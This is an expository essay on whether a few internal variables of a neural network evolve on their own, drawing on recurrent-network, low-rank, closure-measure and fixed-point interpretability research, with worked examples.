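# Explaining Neural Networks by Low-Dimensional Subspaces That Evolve on Their Own

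## What it means to explain a network by a few of its internal variables

An artificial neural network computes with thousands of numbers, and the largest networks use far more. A low-dimensional explanation describes a network by a few combinations of those numbers. The explanation is correct if these combinations, together with the network's input, are enough to work out what the network does next on some task. A correct explanation lets a person follow on paper a computation that nobody could follow number by number, but a false one can look just as convincing.

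In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex. They point out that researchers can already record every weight and every activation in a network.

### Units, weights and two kinds of network

A network consists of units, each holding a number called its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activation raises or lowers another's. To update a unit, the network multiplies the incoming activations by their weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. After that, the weights normally stay fixed and only the activations change.

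A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so that it carries a state through time:

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + B u(t))

Here x(t) is the list of all activations at time t, u(t) is the input, W and B contain the recurrent and input weights, and f is the nonlinear function. The current state and input determine the next state. The output is often a weighted sum of the activations.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, work through a stack of layers instead. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, so that the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs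 of all earlier layers. Components called attention heads also move information from one token's stream to another's. People who say that a transformer's variables evolve usually mean that they change from layer to layer. Layers are only loosely like time steps, since a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and a transformer has different weights in each layer.

We look at combinations of units because a single unit often has no clear meaning by itself. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behaviour, so no single coordinate is especially meaningful. Neurons are separate objects, but many of them respond to several task quantities at once, as Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) explain in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*.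 The units of trained recurrent networks often do the same.

### Activation space, with three units

The activation of one unit is a point on a line, and the activations of two units together are a point in a plane. *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically* extends this to n recorded neurons, whose joint activity is a point in n-dimensional space. For a network, this is its activation space, with one axis for each unit. As the network runs, the point traces a trajectory.

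Suppose three units have activations a, b and c, and on some task c always equals a + b. The states (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) can then occur, but (1, 2, 0) cannot. All the permitted states lie on a plane through the origin, which is a subspace spanned by the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For example, (1, 2, 3) is the first direction plus twice the second. Two numbers are therefore enough to specify the state of all three units. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) illustrates the same situation with three neurons whose firing rates always stay on a plane.

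If a disturbance moves the network to (1, 2, 0), projecting this state onto the subspace gives the nearest point on the sheet, (0, 1, 1). The projection discards the difference, (1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to the sheet. If the two coordinates on the sheet are the reduced variables, the few quantities used in the shorter description, then the discarded part belongs to the complement, which is all the activity that the reduced variables leave out.

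Activity may also stay within a smaller part of the sheet, such as a ring. The ring is an example of a manifold, a possibly curved surface (here a curve) on which activity lies. One number, an angle, specifies where on the ring the activity is, but the flat space containing the ring needs two dimensions. Neuroscientists call these the intrinsic and the embedding dimensionality. The embedding dimensionality can be much larger. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, gives the example of grid cells, neurons that help a rat keep track of its location. Their activity lies on the surface of a doughnut, which has two intrinsic dimensions. The doughnut lies in a subspace of about six dimensions, within a space that has one dimension for each of more than a hundred neurons.

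The usual tool for finding a subspace is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which recorded activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining activity varies most, and so on. Because the method is linear, it can find the sheet but not the ring. Humphries points out that the number of dimensions it returns is therefore only an upper limit on the intrinsic number.

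Neuroscientists used these pictures first. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* dates an early example to 2003, when Mark Stopfer and his colleagues described how the locust encodes smells, and similar findings in the primate cortex followed. Sussillo and Barak applied the approach to trained recurrent networks in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), and by 2019 researchers had found line attractors (lines of states, at any of which the activity can stay) in networks that classify the sentiment of a text. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) highlights one study that reduced a trained network to a circuit of two variables. More recent work includes *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025). People who study language models reached similar ideas by starting from the architecture. Elhage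 and colleagues treated subspaces of the residual stream as channels between layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that layers write features into small subspaces from which later layers read them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, performs a counting task.

### Three claims that often pass for one

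Someone who reports that a network "computes in two dimensions" may mean any of the following.

1. The variance claim: activity varies mostly along a few directions.
2. The decoding claim: an observer can read a task quantity off those directions.
3. The autonomy claim: those directions carry the computation by themselves. Their next values depend on their present values and the network's input, and not on the complement.

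Explaining a network by a few internal variables requires that those variables be autonomous, meaning that they evolve on their own. Most of the familiar evidence concerns how much variance the variables capture and what can be decoded from them, but variables can do well on both measures without being autonomous.

For example, if the three-unit network's activity off the sheet is a hundredth the size of its activity on the sheet, the sheet holds about 99.99% of the variance. But if the weights multiply the off-sheet activity by fifty as they map it back onto the sheet, it shifts the reduced variables by half their own size at every step. This influence of the complement on the next values of the reduced variables is called leakage. Principal component analysis measures the size of the activity but not how the weights act on it.

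High variance does not guarantee a connection with the output. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023) trained two networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on cue. One began training with small output weights and the other with large ones. Both learned the task, and four principal components hold 90% of the variance in one network and five in the other. Reconstructing the output from the two largest components gave an R² of 0.99 for the network that began with small weights and 0.005 for the other, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and around 0 is a useless one. In the network that began with large weights, activity in those two components turned the same way whichever way the output turned, so a plot of them would not show which signal the network was producing. The directions that produced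 the output were among those with little variance, and it took eight components to raise R² above 0.9.

Another reason to discount the variance claim is that the tasks may be too simple. Perich thinks we should probably expect low dimensionality when an experiment confines an animal to a narrow set of stimuli and movements, and Humphries warns that a simple task may use only a few of the available dimensions. The same caution applies to a network tested on one small task.

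Decoding goes further, since it ties the activity to a high-level variable, a quantity in a human description of the task. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line so far. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict the count) reaches an R² of 0.985 after the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe can therefore predict a variable almost perfectly even when the network does not represent it along a straight line.

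Decoding also does not show that the network uses what the observer reads. Showing that requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the count subspace at one early layer and found that predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line stood at 42 characters and replaced the activity in the subspace with the average activity for other counts. (This is related to the interchange intervention, which takes the replacement from another input.) Changing the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar deletion experiment, in which line-breaking errors rose sharply, and more so for wider lines, while deleting a random subspace of the same size did no harm. These results are good evidence that line-breaking depends on the count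 subspace, but they do not rule out that activity outside the subspace also affects what happens in it next.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network to steer an agent along a track and stop in a reward zone. The agent's speed varied at random, and on half the trials no cue marked the zone, so on those trials the network had to work out the agent's location by adding up its speed over time. The network's two leading principal components formed a loop that matched positions on the track, and a decoder could recover the agent's location from them. Hawes and Nolan then held the two components at the values for a chosen location. The agent never stopped when those values came from far outside the reward zone, but stopped all along the track when they came from inside the zone or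 just before it.

Many analyses would stop after finding two variables that can be decoded and that steer behaviour, but Hawes and Nolan also split the recurrent weights into modes, simple pieces ordered from strongest to weakest. The two strongest modes line up closely with the two leading components. In tests at half the training speeds, cutting the input to these two modes from the weaker ones quickly reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero, while cutting the input to the weaker modes left it above 99%. A second experiment shows that the weaker modes are needed to correct errors in the location estimate. After a one-step change of speed, the estimate overshoots or undershoots. The intact network corrects it on the next step, but a network reduced to its two strongest modes before that step does not.

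The two leading variables are therefore not autonomous, and the leakage into them carries the correction that keeps the estimate accurate. Hawes and Nolan show this mainly in one representative network, but the clamping results held in networks with other starting weights and settings. In a second task, set in a two-dimensional maze, removing the weaker modes caused the same failure of correction.

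### Two readings of a manifold

The word "manifold" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a compact summary of recorded data (the descriptive reading) or the space in which the dynamics take place, with a rule stated on the manifold that determines how activity changes (the dynamical reading). Fehrman and Meliza (2025), in *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, express both readings as equations. The descriptive reading requires only z = Gx, where G compresses the full activity x into a few variables z. The dynamical reading instead expresses the full activity in terms of those variables, x = Fz + noise, and adds a rule that determines the next z from the current z, the input and some noise. Being able to compute z = Gx does not guarantee that such a rule exists.

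Humphries makes a similar distinction between a weak principle, that dimension reduction is a convenient tool for making sense of neural data, and a strong principle, that the circuit is a system of few dimensions which many neurons happen to implement. He suspects that both apply in the brain. Langdon and colleagues are stricter and hold that a manifold without a link to causal mechanisms gives "only a descriptive model". In one of their examples, the activity of neurons that signal which way an animal is facing lies on a ring. Models can produce very similar dynamics on that ring either through excitation between neighbouring neurons or through structured inhibition between groups of cells, so the ring alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

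Some evidence from brains suggests that a manifold is more than a description of neural activity. In an experiment recounted in The Transmitter, Sadtler and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to set how a monkey's neural activity mapped to behaviour, and found that the manifold constrained how the monkey could change its activity. *A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich and Narain, 2025) accordingly defines a manifold as the set of collective states open to a population of neurons given its wiring and the animal's behaviour. But limiting which states the activity can reach does not determine how it moves between them.

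In artificial networks, researchers can look for the rule directly. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, search trained networks for attracting invariant manifolds. Activity that starts on such a surface stays there, and nearby activity moves towards it. The motion on the surface serves as a model with orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than the network. Researchers can also build the rule in. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) contrasts finding low-dimensional structure in recorded activity with designing connections that keep activity in a chosen subspace. Pollock and Jazayeri (2020), in *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics*, constructed a working-memory network whose state drifts and diffuses around a ring. Suitable wiring can guarantee autonomy, but in a network not designed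 this way, the most one can usually hope for is de facto autonomy, which holds to a good approximation under the conditions the network meets, though the wiring does not guarantee it.

### What the explanation has to deliver

Anyone who explains a network by a few of its variables, and claims that those variables are autonomous, should give readers four things. These may or may not also amount to a mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense, which is an account of parts, activities and organisation.

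1. The reduced variables, with a formula that computes them from the full activity. They also have to yield the output, a condition that the two largest components of Schuessler and colleagues' second network fail.
2. A rule for their evolution that takes in only the reduced variables and the network's input. The rule makes the picture testable: start it from a measured state, run it forward and compare the result with the network.
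3. A mapping to high-level variables. For the agent on the track it assigns a position to each point on the loop, and for the language model a number of characters to each point on a curve. Without the mapping one has a smaller dynamical system, but no account of the task.
4. A stated range of inputs over which the first three hold.

The range of inputs is the easiest detail to leave out of such an explanation, and the agent on the track shows how leaving it out can mislead. At the speeds used in training, a version of the network with only its five strongest modes still earned more than 75% of the rewards. Someone who tested it only at those speeds could reasonably conclude that a few modes account for most of the network's performance. But at half those speeds, even a version with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials. Hawes and Nolan also needed more principal components for near-perfect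 reward at unfamiliar speeds, more than 35 compared with 15 at familiar ones. The number of variables a network needs therefore depends on the inputs and the accuracy required.

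## When a few variables evolve on their own

If the reduced variables are autonomous, two network states that agree on them and receive the same input will still agree on them one step later, even if the states differ in everything else. For a linear network, this condition can be written as a short equation.

### The exact condition

Leave out the input and the nonlinear function for now, so that an update only multiplies the activity by the weights: x′ = Wx, where x′ is the next state. Let the reduced variables be z = Qx, where Q has one row for each variable. Two states with the same z differ by some vector d with Qd = 0. Autonomy requires that this difference stay invisible after the update, so QWd must be zero too. That holds for every such d exactly when some small square matrix L satisfies

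QW = LQ

because then z′ = QWx = LQx = Lz. For two reduced variables L contains four numbers, however many units the network has. An input changes little: if x′ = Wx + Bu, then z′ = Lz + QBu.

This is easy to confuse with the condition that activity stays inside a subspace. If the columns of U span the subspace, activity that starts there remains there when WU = UL. The two equations look like mirror images, and they block influence in opposite directions. To see this, split the state into the reduced variables z and the complement c:

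z′ = Lz + Ec

c′ = Sz + Tc

The condition QW = LQ makes E zero, so the complement cannot affect z, although z may still affect the complement. The condition WU = UL makes S zero, so activity inside the subspace stays there. This second condition does not constrain E, so if a disturbance puts activity outside the subspace, that activity can change z. A network can meet either condition without the other.

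Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, analyse a physical system that meets QW = LQ exactly. Walkers move at random on a line. Springs join each walker to its neighbours, and a restoring force of strength θ pulls each walker towards its own resting place. No single walker evolves on its own, because its neighbours pull on it. But each spring pulls its two walkers equally hard in opposite directions, so the spring forces cancel in the average. Whatever the strength of the springs, each step therefore multiplies the average displacement by 1 − θ and adds the average of the noise. Here Q is a row of equal entries, every column of W adds up to 1 − θ, and L is the number 1 − θ.

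The average is just as autonomous when there are no springs. Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such a variable "statistically autonomous" rather than emergent. So a variable in a neural network can be autonomous even if it doesn't result from interactions between the units.

### A network of two units

Most networks are less tidy. Consider two units with these updates:

x₁′ = 0.9 x₁ + 0.05 x₂

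x₂′ = 0.5 x₁ + 0.2 x₂

Someone explaining the network by its first unit alone might drop the 0.05 because it is small and keep the rule "multiply by 0.9". Starting from (1, 0), the network and the rule compare as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Rule "multiply by 0.9" | x₁ + 0.068 x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.550 | 0.810 | 0.872 |
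| 3 | 0.779 | 0.528 | 0.729 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.495 | 0.656 | 0.761 |

The rule is right for one step, but its prediction is 6% too low after three steps and 28% too low after ten. The first unit's value does eventually shrink by a constant factor, though. The ratio of each value to the previous one starts at 0.900, rises to 0.928 and then 0.933, and settles at 0.934.

This happens because of the eigenvalues of W, which are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks activity along certain directions. Here they are about 0.934 and 0.166. Activity along the direction with the factor 0.166 falls below half a percent of its starting size in three steps. The remaining activity lies on the line x₂ = 0.681 x₁, where the first unit's update becomes 0.9 x₁ + 0.05 × 0.681 x₁, or 0.934 x₁. Anyone who recorded the network after the first few steps would conclude that the first unit's activity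 shrinks by a fixed factor as if the unit were alone, and they would be correct for those recordings.

This is de facto autonomy. For Q = (1, 0), the product QW is (0.9, 0.05), which is not a multiple of Q. The first unit looks independent only because the second unit stays in a fixed proportion to it. If we add 2 to the second unit after step 3, the first unit rises to 0.827 at the next step instead of falling to 0.727. A few steps later, it is again multiplied by 0.934 at each step, but it remains about 17% higher than it would otherwise have been.

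The last column of the table shows an exactly autonomous variable, x₁ + 0.068 x₂. From the first step, each entry is 0.934 times the previous one. The added 2 immediately raises this variable by 0.136, and the variable then continues to shrink by a factor of 0.934 at each step.

After a few steps the activity lies along the direction (1, 0.681), but the autonomous variable weights the units by (1, 0.068). Principal component analysis of the later steps would find the line on which the activity lies, and projecting onto that line would give a multiple of x₁ + 0.681 x₂, which is not autonomous. The activity's direction and the autonomous variable's weights agree when W is symmetric, meaning that any two units influence each other equally, but a recurrent network need not be symmetric.

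### Recurrent networks of low rank

Giving a network a low-rank weight matrix guarantees autonomy. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to compose it, so the units in a low-rank network can affect one another through only a few channels. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) worked out what such networks can do.

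In the simplest case the rank is one, and the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units. The units pool their outputs into a single number, using the weights n, and the network sends that number back to every unit, scaled by the weights m. In continuous time, with no input:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + mᵢ s, where s = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(xⱼ)

The left side is the rate at which unit i changes, τ is a time constant that sets how fast it responds, and φ is a function such as tanh that flattens out for large values. Now split the activity into a part along m and a remainder at right angles to it, x = κm + e. The pooled signal pushes only along m, so nothing sustains the remainder:

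τ de/dt = −e

It decays exponentially and falls below 1% of its starting size after five time constants. Once it has gone, every xⱼ equals κmⱼ, and what is left is

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(mⱼκ)

Only κ appears on the right-hand side, so its current value determines its later values. If every mⱼ is 1, every nⱼ is 2 and φ is tanh, the equation becomes τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. It has stable resting points near 1.9 and −1.9 and an unstable one at zero. A network of any size with these weights stores one bit in the sign of κ.

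At rank R there are R pairs of patterns and R variables κ. Each κ follows an equation of the same form, in which the sum inside φ runs over all R of them. An input that reaches the units through a fixed pattern adds one more variable, a smoothed copy of the input, which also enters inside φ. A network of a thousand units with rank-two weights and one input therefore reduces to three variables. Beiran and colleagues point out that these equations hold for a network of any finite size, whatever the entries of its patterns. The equations no longer hold if the weights also have a full-rank random part, as they did in earlier studies of such networks, and a network trained without a rank limit is not guaranteed to reduce in this way.

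The derivation has a catch. While the remainder e lasts, it sits inside φ and affects κ, so κ is exactly autonomous only after the activity has settled onto the subspace. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, avoid this by changing both the network and the variable. Their units first add up their weighted inputs and then apply the nonlinear function:

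τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(Wr + input)

With the same rank-one weights they define κ as the pooled number itself, (1/N) Σ nⱼrⱼ, instead of the projection onto m. Multiplying the equation by the weights n gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ + inputᵢ)

which holds from any starting state, with no waiting. The weights n play the part of Q in QW = LQ, and m plays the part of U in WU = UL. Here, as in the two-unit network, reading the activity along the direction in which it lies gives a variable with leakage, at least for a while, and reading it with the other set of weights gives one without.

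Dinc and colleagues build a theory of the brain, called the latent computation framework, on this idea. They call a set of variables a "latent processing unit" if it is closed in this way and the synapses can be tuned to give it any dynamics. The theory is meant to explain how behaviour can remain stable over weeks while individual neurons change what they respond to. The theory is a hypothesis about brains, but the algebra applies to any recurrent network of this form.

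The few latent variables affect the units through tanh, which curves the surface on which the activity lies and can raise the activity's embedding dimensionality. Describing a network's activity can therefore take many principal components even when only two autonomous variables determine it.

Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-two network to remember two bits, each set by input pulses. The plane of the two latent variables contained four stable points, one for each combination of bits. A steady input to one channel eliminated two of them. The network still had the same two latent variables, but the input had changed how they evolved, so a rule for their evolution has to include the input.

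### What rank does not settle

Beiran and colleagues prove that low-rank networks can produce many kinds of behaviour, so knowing a network's rank reveals little about its mechanism. They divide the units into populations, groups whose pattern entries come from the same bell-shaped distribution. With enough populations, a network of rank R with a constant input can approximate any dynamics in R variables as closely as one likes.

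The proof relies on the sum (1/N) Σ nⱼφ(mⱼκ + inputⱼ) having the same form as a feedforward network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden units are m, the constant input sets their thresholds, and the weights out are n. By a classical theorem, such a network can approximate any reasonable function if it has enough hidden units. Here, that function gives the speed of κ at each point.

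The populations shape this function. With a single population centred on zero, the network has at most two stable resting points, however high its rank. It can also have a cycle or a continuous ring of resting points. Two populations are enough for three stable points at rank one. One population pushes κ strongly towards zero but saturates when κ is still small, while the other pushes κ away from zero and saturates much later. Near zero, the first population has the stronger effect, so κ returns to zero. Further out, only the second still responds to changes in κ, and κ settles away from zero.

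The theorem covers only a bounded region of values. Outside it, φ saturates and κ shrinks back. The theorem also doesn't specify how many populations a given behaviour needs. Beiran and colleagues tried to use rank-two networks to reproduce the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of an uneven, self-sustaining oscillation. Fifteen populations produced the right kind of cycle, but with errors in its shape and frequency. Thirty-five matched it much better in the equations for infinitely large networks, but simulated networks with 2,000 units per population did not improve, because chance variation in the weights grew with the number of populations.

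Given the theorem, I wouldn't treat a good low-rank fit as an explanation. The fit establishes that R variables suffice, but almost any account of what those variables do remains possible.

### Surfaces that attract activity

Autonomy can also arise without low-rank weights if the complement changes much faster than the reduced variables. The complement then quickly settles at a value c = h(z) that depends on the reduced variables z. Substituting h(z) for c in the rule for z leaves a rule in z alone. The states that satisfy c = h(z) form an attracting slow manifold, which nearby activity approaches quickly and then moves along slowly. The line x₂ = 0.681 x₁ in the two-unit network is a simple example. Each step multiplies the distance from the line by 0.166 and activity along it by 0.934.

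Beiran and colleagues found a curved one in rank-two networks whose feedback is equally strong in every direction of the plane. In the equations for an infinitely large network, every point on a ring is a stable resting state, so the network could hold any angle indefinitely. In a network of 1,000 units, chance correlations between the weights break the symmetry and usually leave only two stable points on the ring. Activity still falls onto the ring quickly, but then drifts slowly along it until it reaches one of them. A reduced rule that keeps the angle fixed is therefore right only over a short period, and over a longer one the rule must include the drift to one of two values.

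Sustaining such a slow variable takes many units. Dinc and colleagues built networks from units that respond within about a millisecond. A thousand units were enough to sustain a latent variable about as fast as the units themselves, but one that lasted for seconds took roughly a million. A rough calculation gives the same figure. For small κ the reduced equation becomes τ dκ/dt = −(1 − g)κ, where g is the average of the products mᵢnᵢ, so κ decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − g). Stretching one millisecond to one second requires g to be within 0.001 of 1. An average over N random products typically differs from its target by about 1/√N, which is 0.001 when N is a million. Training can tune the weights more finely than random sampling does, but a slower variable still requires g to be closer to 1.

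### Measures of closure

The conditions so far require the network's equations. Other definitions use probabilities, so they can be applied to noisy systems and to recordings. Physicists treat closure as a mark of a proper level of description. For example, *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) counts a level as well defined if it is closed. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of closure for a variable z computed from a full state x.

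- Informational closure: the past of z predicts the future of z as well as the past of x does. Knowing the full state adds nothing.
- Causal closure: sort the possible pasts of x into groups that give the same probabilities for the future of z, then sort the pasts of z in the same way. The variable is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one.
- Computational closure: build the smallest model that predicts x from its own past, and the smallest that predicts z from its own past. The variable is computationally closed if merging states of the model for x yields the model for z.

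Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When z depends only on the present state x, both imply computational closure, but computational closure implies neither. Their counterexample is a system with four states. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let z record whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. If all four states are equally likely at the start, z behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, so its past doesn't help predict its future. The smallest model of z has a single state. Merging all the states of any model produces this single-state model, so z is computationally closed. But the full state determines the next value of z, so z is not informationally closed. Computational closure alone therefore doesn't show that a variable evolves on its own.

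Barnett and Seth call a high-level variable dynamically independent if it is informationally closed, meaning that it receives zero transfer entropy from the full system. Rosas and colleagues developed their theory from this concept. Transfer entropy is the amount by which one process's past improves predictions of another process beyond what the other's own past provides. The average of the random walkers is dynamically independent, and Liardi and colleagues calculate that the transfer entropy from any walker to the average is zero at every spring strength.

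A neural example is the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory whose weights store a handful of patterns. The reduced variables are the overlaps, which measure how closely the current activity resembles each stored pattern. Rosas and colleagues show that the total input to every unit depends on the activity only through these overlaps, so the overlaps alone determine the probabilities of the next state and hence of the next overlaps. Five stored patterns therefore give five closed variables, even though each unit switches on and off at random. As in the low-rank networks, this happens because the weights are a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each pattern.

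All these measures need careful interpretation. For example, pure noise is informationally closed because nothing predicts it, and a quantity that never changes is closed too. Rosas and colleagues filter out such cases by looking at the smallest predictive model, which has only one state for pure noise. In a network, one can also check whether the variable helps produce the output.

The definitions allow predictions from z's entire past, which can reveal the complement. In the two-unit network without noise, two successive values of the first unit determine the second, since x₂ = (x₁′ − 0.9x₁)/0.05. The first unit's history therefore predicts its future perfectly, although its present value does not. To support a rule that uses only present values, the test must use the present value alone.

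A low score can also mislead. Transfer entropy between the walkers grows with the square of the spring strength, so a coupling a tenth as strong produces a hundredth of the transfer entropy, and Liardi and colleagues warn that the measure may miss weak interactions. They also show that the information one quantity carries about another can be zero either because the two are independent or because one of them never varied. A complement that stayed constant throughout a recording will therefore seem to have no influence, however strongly the weights connect it to the reduced variables. Deliberately disturbing the complement shows whether it has an influence.

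### Where autonomy runs out

De facto autonomy holds only within limits, and one of them is the range of inputs. In the two-unit network, the first unit's value is multiplied by 0.934 at each step as long as nothing drives the second unit. If the second unit receives a constant input of 0.1 at every step, the first settles at about 0.09 instead of decaying to zero, which can't happen if each step only multiplies its value by a constant below one. In nonlinear networks, a new input can also push units into the flat part of φ, which changes how strongly the complement affects the reduced variables.

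A rule for how a few variables evolve on their own can fail early or late. The effect of a small leak accumulates over time, as it did for the rule "multiply by 0.9". A rule that depends on an attracting manifold fails at the start, before the activity has reached the manifold.

Noise keeps pushing activity back into the complement. An exactly autonomous variable remains autonomous if the noise is independent of the state, because the noise then acts as one more input, as it does for the average of the walkers. An approximately autonomous variable remains so only if activity in the complement decays. Beiran and colleagues describe a rank-three network in which two of the three variables span a plane containing a cycle. In the idealised equations, activity that starts in the plane circles there indefinitely. But the plane does not attract activity from outside, and in simulations of 1,000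 units, the small irregularities of a finite network pushed every trajectory out of the plane to one of two resting points elsewhere. A two-variable account of the cycle would therefore not predict the simulated network's behaviour, although it would be correct for the idealised equations.

The size of a disturbance matters most when the network is nonlinear. In the rank-one network that stores a bit, κ rests near 1.9. A disturbance at right angles to m, which raises half the units and lowers the other half by the same amount, does not change κ at first. If that amount is 0.1, κ later moves by less than 0.002. If it is 10, the units saturate in opposite directions, their outputs nearly cancel, and κ falls below 0.3 before the disturbance fades and the memory recovers. In a network with a third stable point at zero, like the one with two populations, such a drop could erase the memory permanently.

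## Finding the variables in a trained recurrent network

The closure conditions make it easy to check a proposed set of reduced variables, but they give little help in finding one. Some procedures for finding one start from the recorded activity, others from the weights or from the speed at which the state moves. On a single task, the number of dimensions they find ranges from one to 88.

The task is context-dependent integration. A network receives two noisy signals and a cue that marks one of them as relevant. It has to report whether the relevant signal is positive or negative on average, and ignore the other. Neuroscientists devised the task for monkeys, which judged either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots.

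### Principal components of the activity

Principal component analysis is the usual first step, because it is quick and needs only recordings of the activity. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues trained 20 networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and another 20 on producing a sine wave whose frequency depends on the input. Fewer than ten dimensions captured more than 95% of the variance in activity, so a short explanation seems possible.

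But the activity was already this low-dimensional before training, when the weights were random. Krause and colleagues attribute this to how they scaled the initial weights. An untrained network has no solution to the task, so low-dimensional activity is not evidence that a network has learned one. Principal components are still useful for plotting trajectories and choosing where to look with other methods.

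### Points where the activity stops or slows down

Looking at how the activity moves is more informative. Let F(x) be the velocity of the network's state at x under a constant input. A fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. A stable fixed point attracts nearby activity from every direction, while a saddle attracts it along some directions and repels it along others.

Running a network until it settles will find stable fixed points, but it will not find saddles. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, solved this by defining the quantity

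q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero only at fixed points. They minimised q numerically from many starting states, which they took from the trajectories that the network follows during its task. Sometimes the minimisation ends at a small value above zero. Such a state is a slow point, where the activity creeps instead of stopping.

At each point they then computed the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in any unit on the velocity of every unit. Close to a fixed point x\*, the velocity is approximately J(x − x\*), so the network behaves like a linear one and eigenvectors supply its autonomous variables. Sussillo and Barak illustrate their search with a system of two variables:

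dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has stable fixed points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin. The eigenvalues of J at the origin are about 0.37 and −1.37, so near the origin the combination x₁ + 0.73x₂ grows at a rate of 0.37 whatever the rest of the state is. Its sign determines which stable point the system goes to. This rule holds only locally, since at (1, ½) the combination equals 1.37 and no longer grows.

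Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits, each set by brief input pulses. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To find out whether the saddles mattered, they increased the size of a bit-flipping pulse from zero in small steps. The trajectories passed closer and closer to a saddle until, with a large enough pulse, they crossed to the new memory.

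They also trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves of 51 frequencies. For every frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation with exactly two unstable directions. The activity circles far from this point, so a linear approximation around the point might not describe it. Even so, the approximation's rate of rotation agreed well with the wave's frequency.

The method produces local descriptions that the analyst has to join up. Marraffa and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot contain two separate fixed points, so it cannot describe a decision between two endpoints. They also object that analysts choose the speed below which a point counts as slow, and that linear approximations are not valid around slow points.

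Sussillo and Barak answer this last objection by requiring the linear term to be larger than both the velocity at the slow point and the error due to curvature. This leaves a ring-shaped zone that is neither too close to the point nor too far from it. They consider the leftover velocity negligible on the time scale of the task. That is reasonable for trials of the usual length, but the velocity may not be negligible for a memory that has to last much longer.

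### Fitting a network of low rank

Low-rank networks have a known reduction to a few variables, so one option is to fit a low-rank network to the trained one. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic give the low-rank network the same inputs as the original and one unit for each original unit. They build its recurrent weights from R pairs of patterns m and n, then adjust these patterns and the input weights until each unit's activity matches that of its counterpart throughout the task. The fit does not use the original network's output. They repeat the fit with larger values of R to see when the match stops improving. The fitted network provides both the R variables and the equation for how they change.

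Rank one was enough for context-dependent integration, but a task that requires comparing two stimuli across a delay needed rank two. Both imitations also performed their tasks when Valente and colleagues connected them to the original output weights. Truncating the original weight matrix to its strongest components worked less well. For context-dependent integration, the truncated matrix needed rank four or five to match the trajectories equally well, and a much higher rank in networks trained with other settings. Truncation would therefore have missed the description with one recurrent variable.

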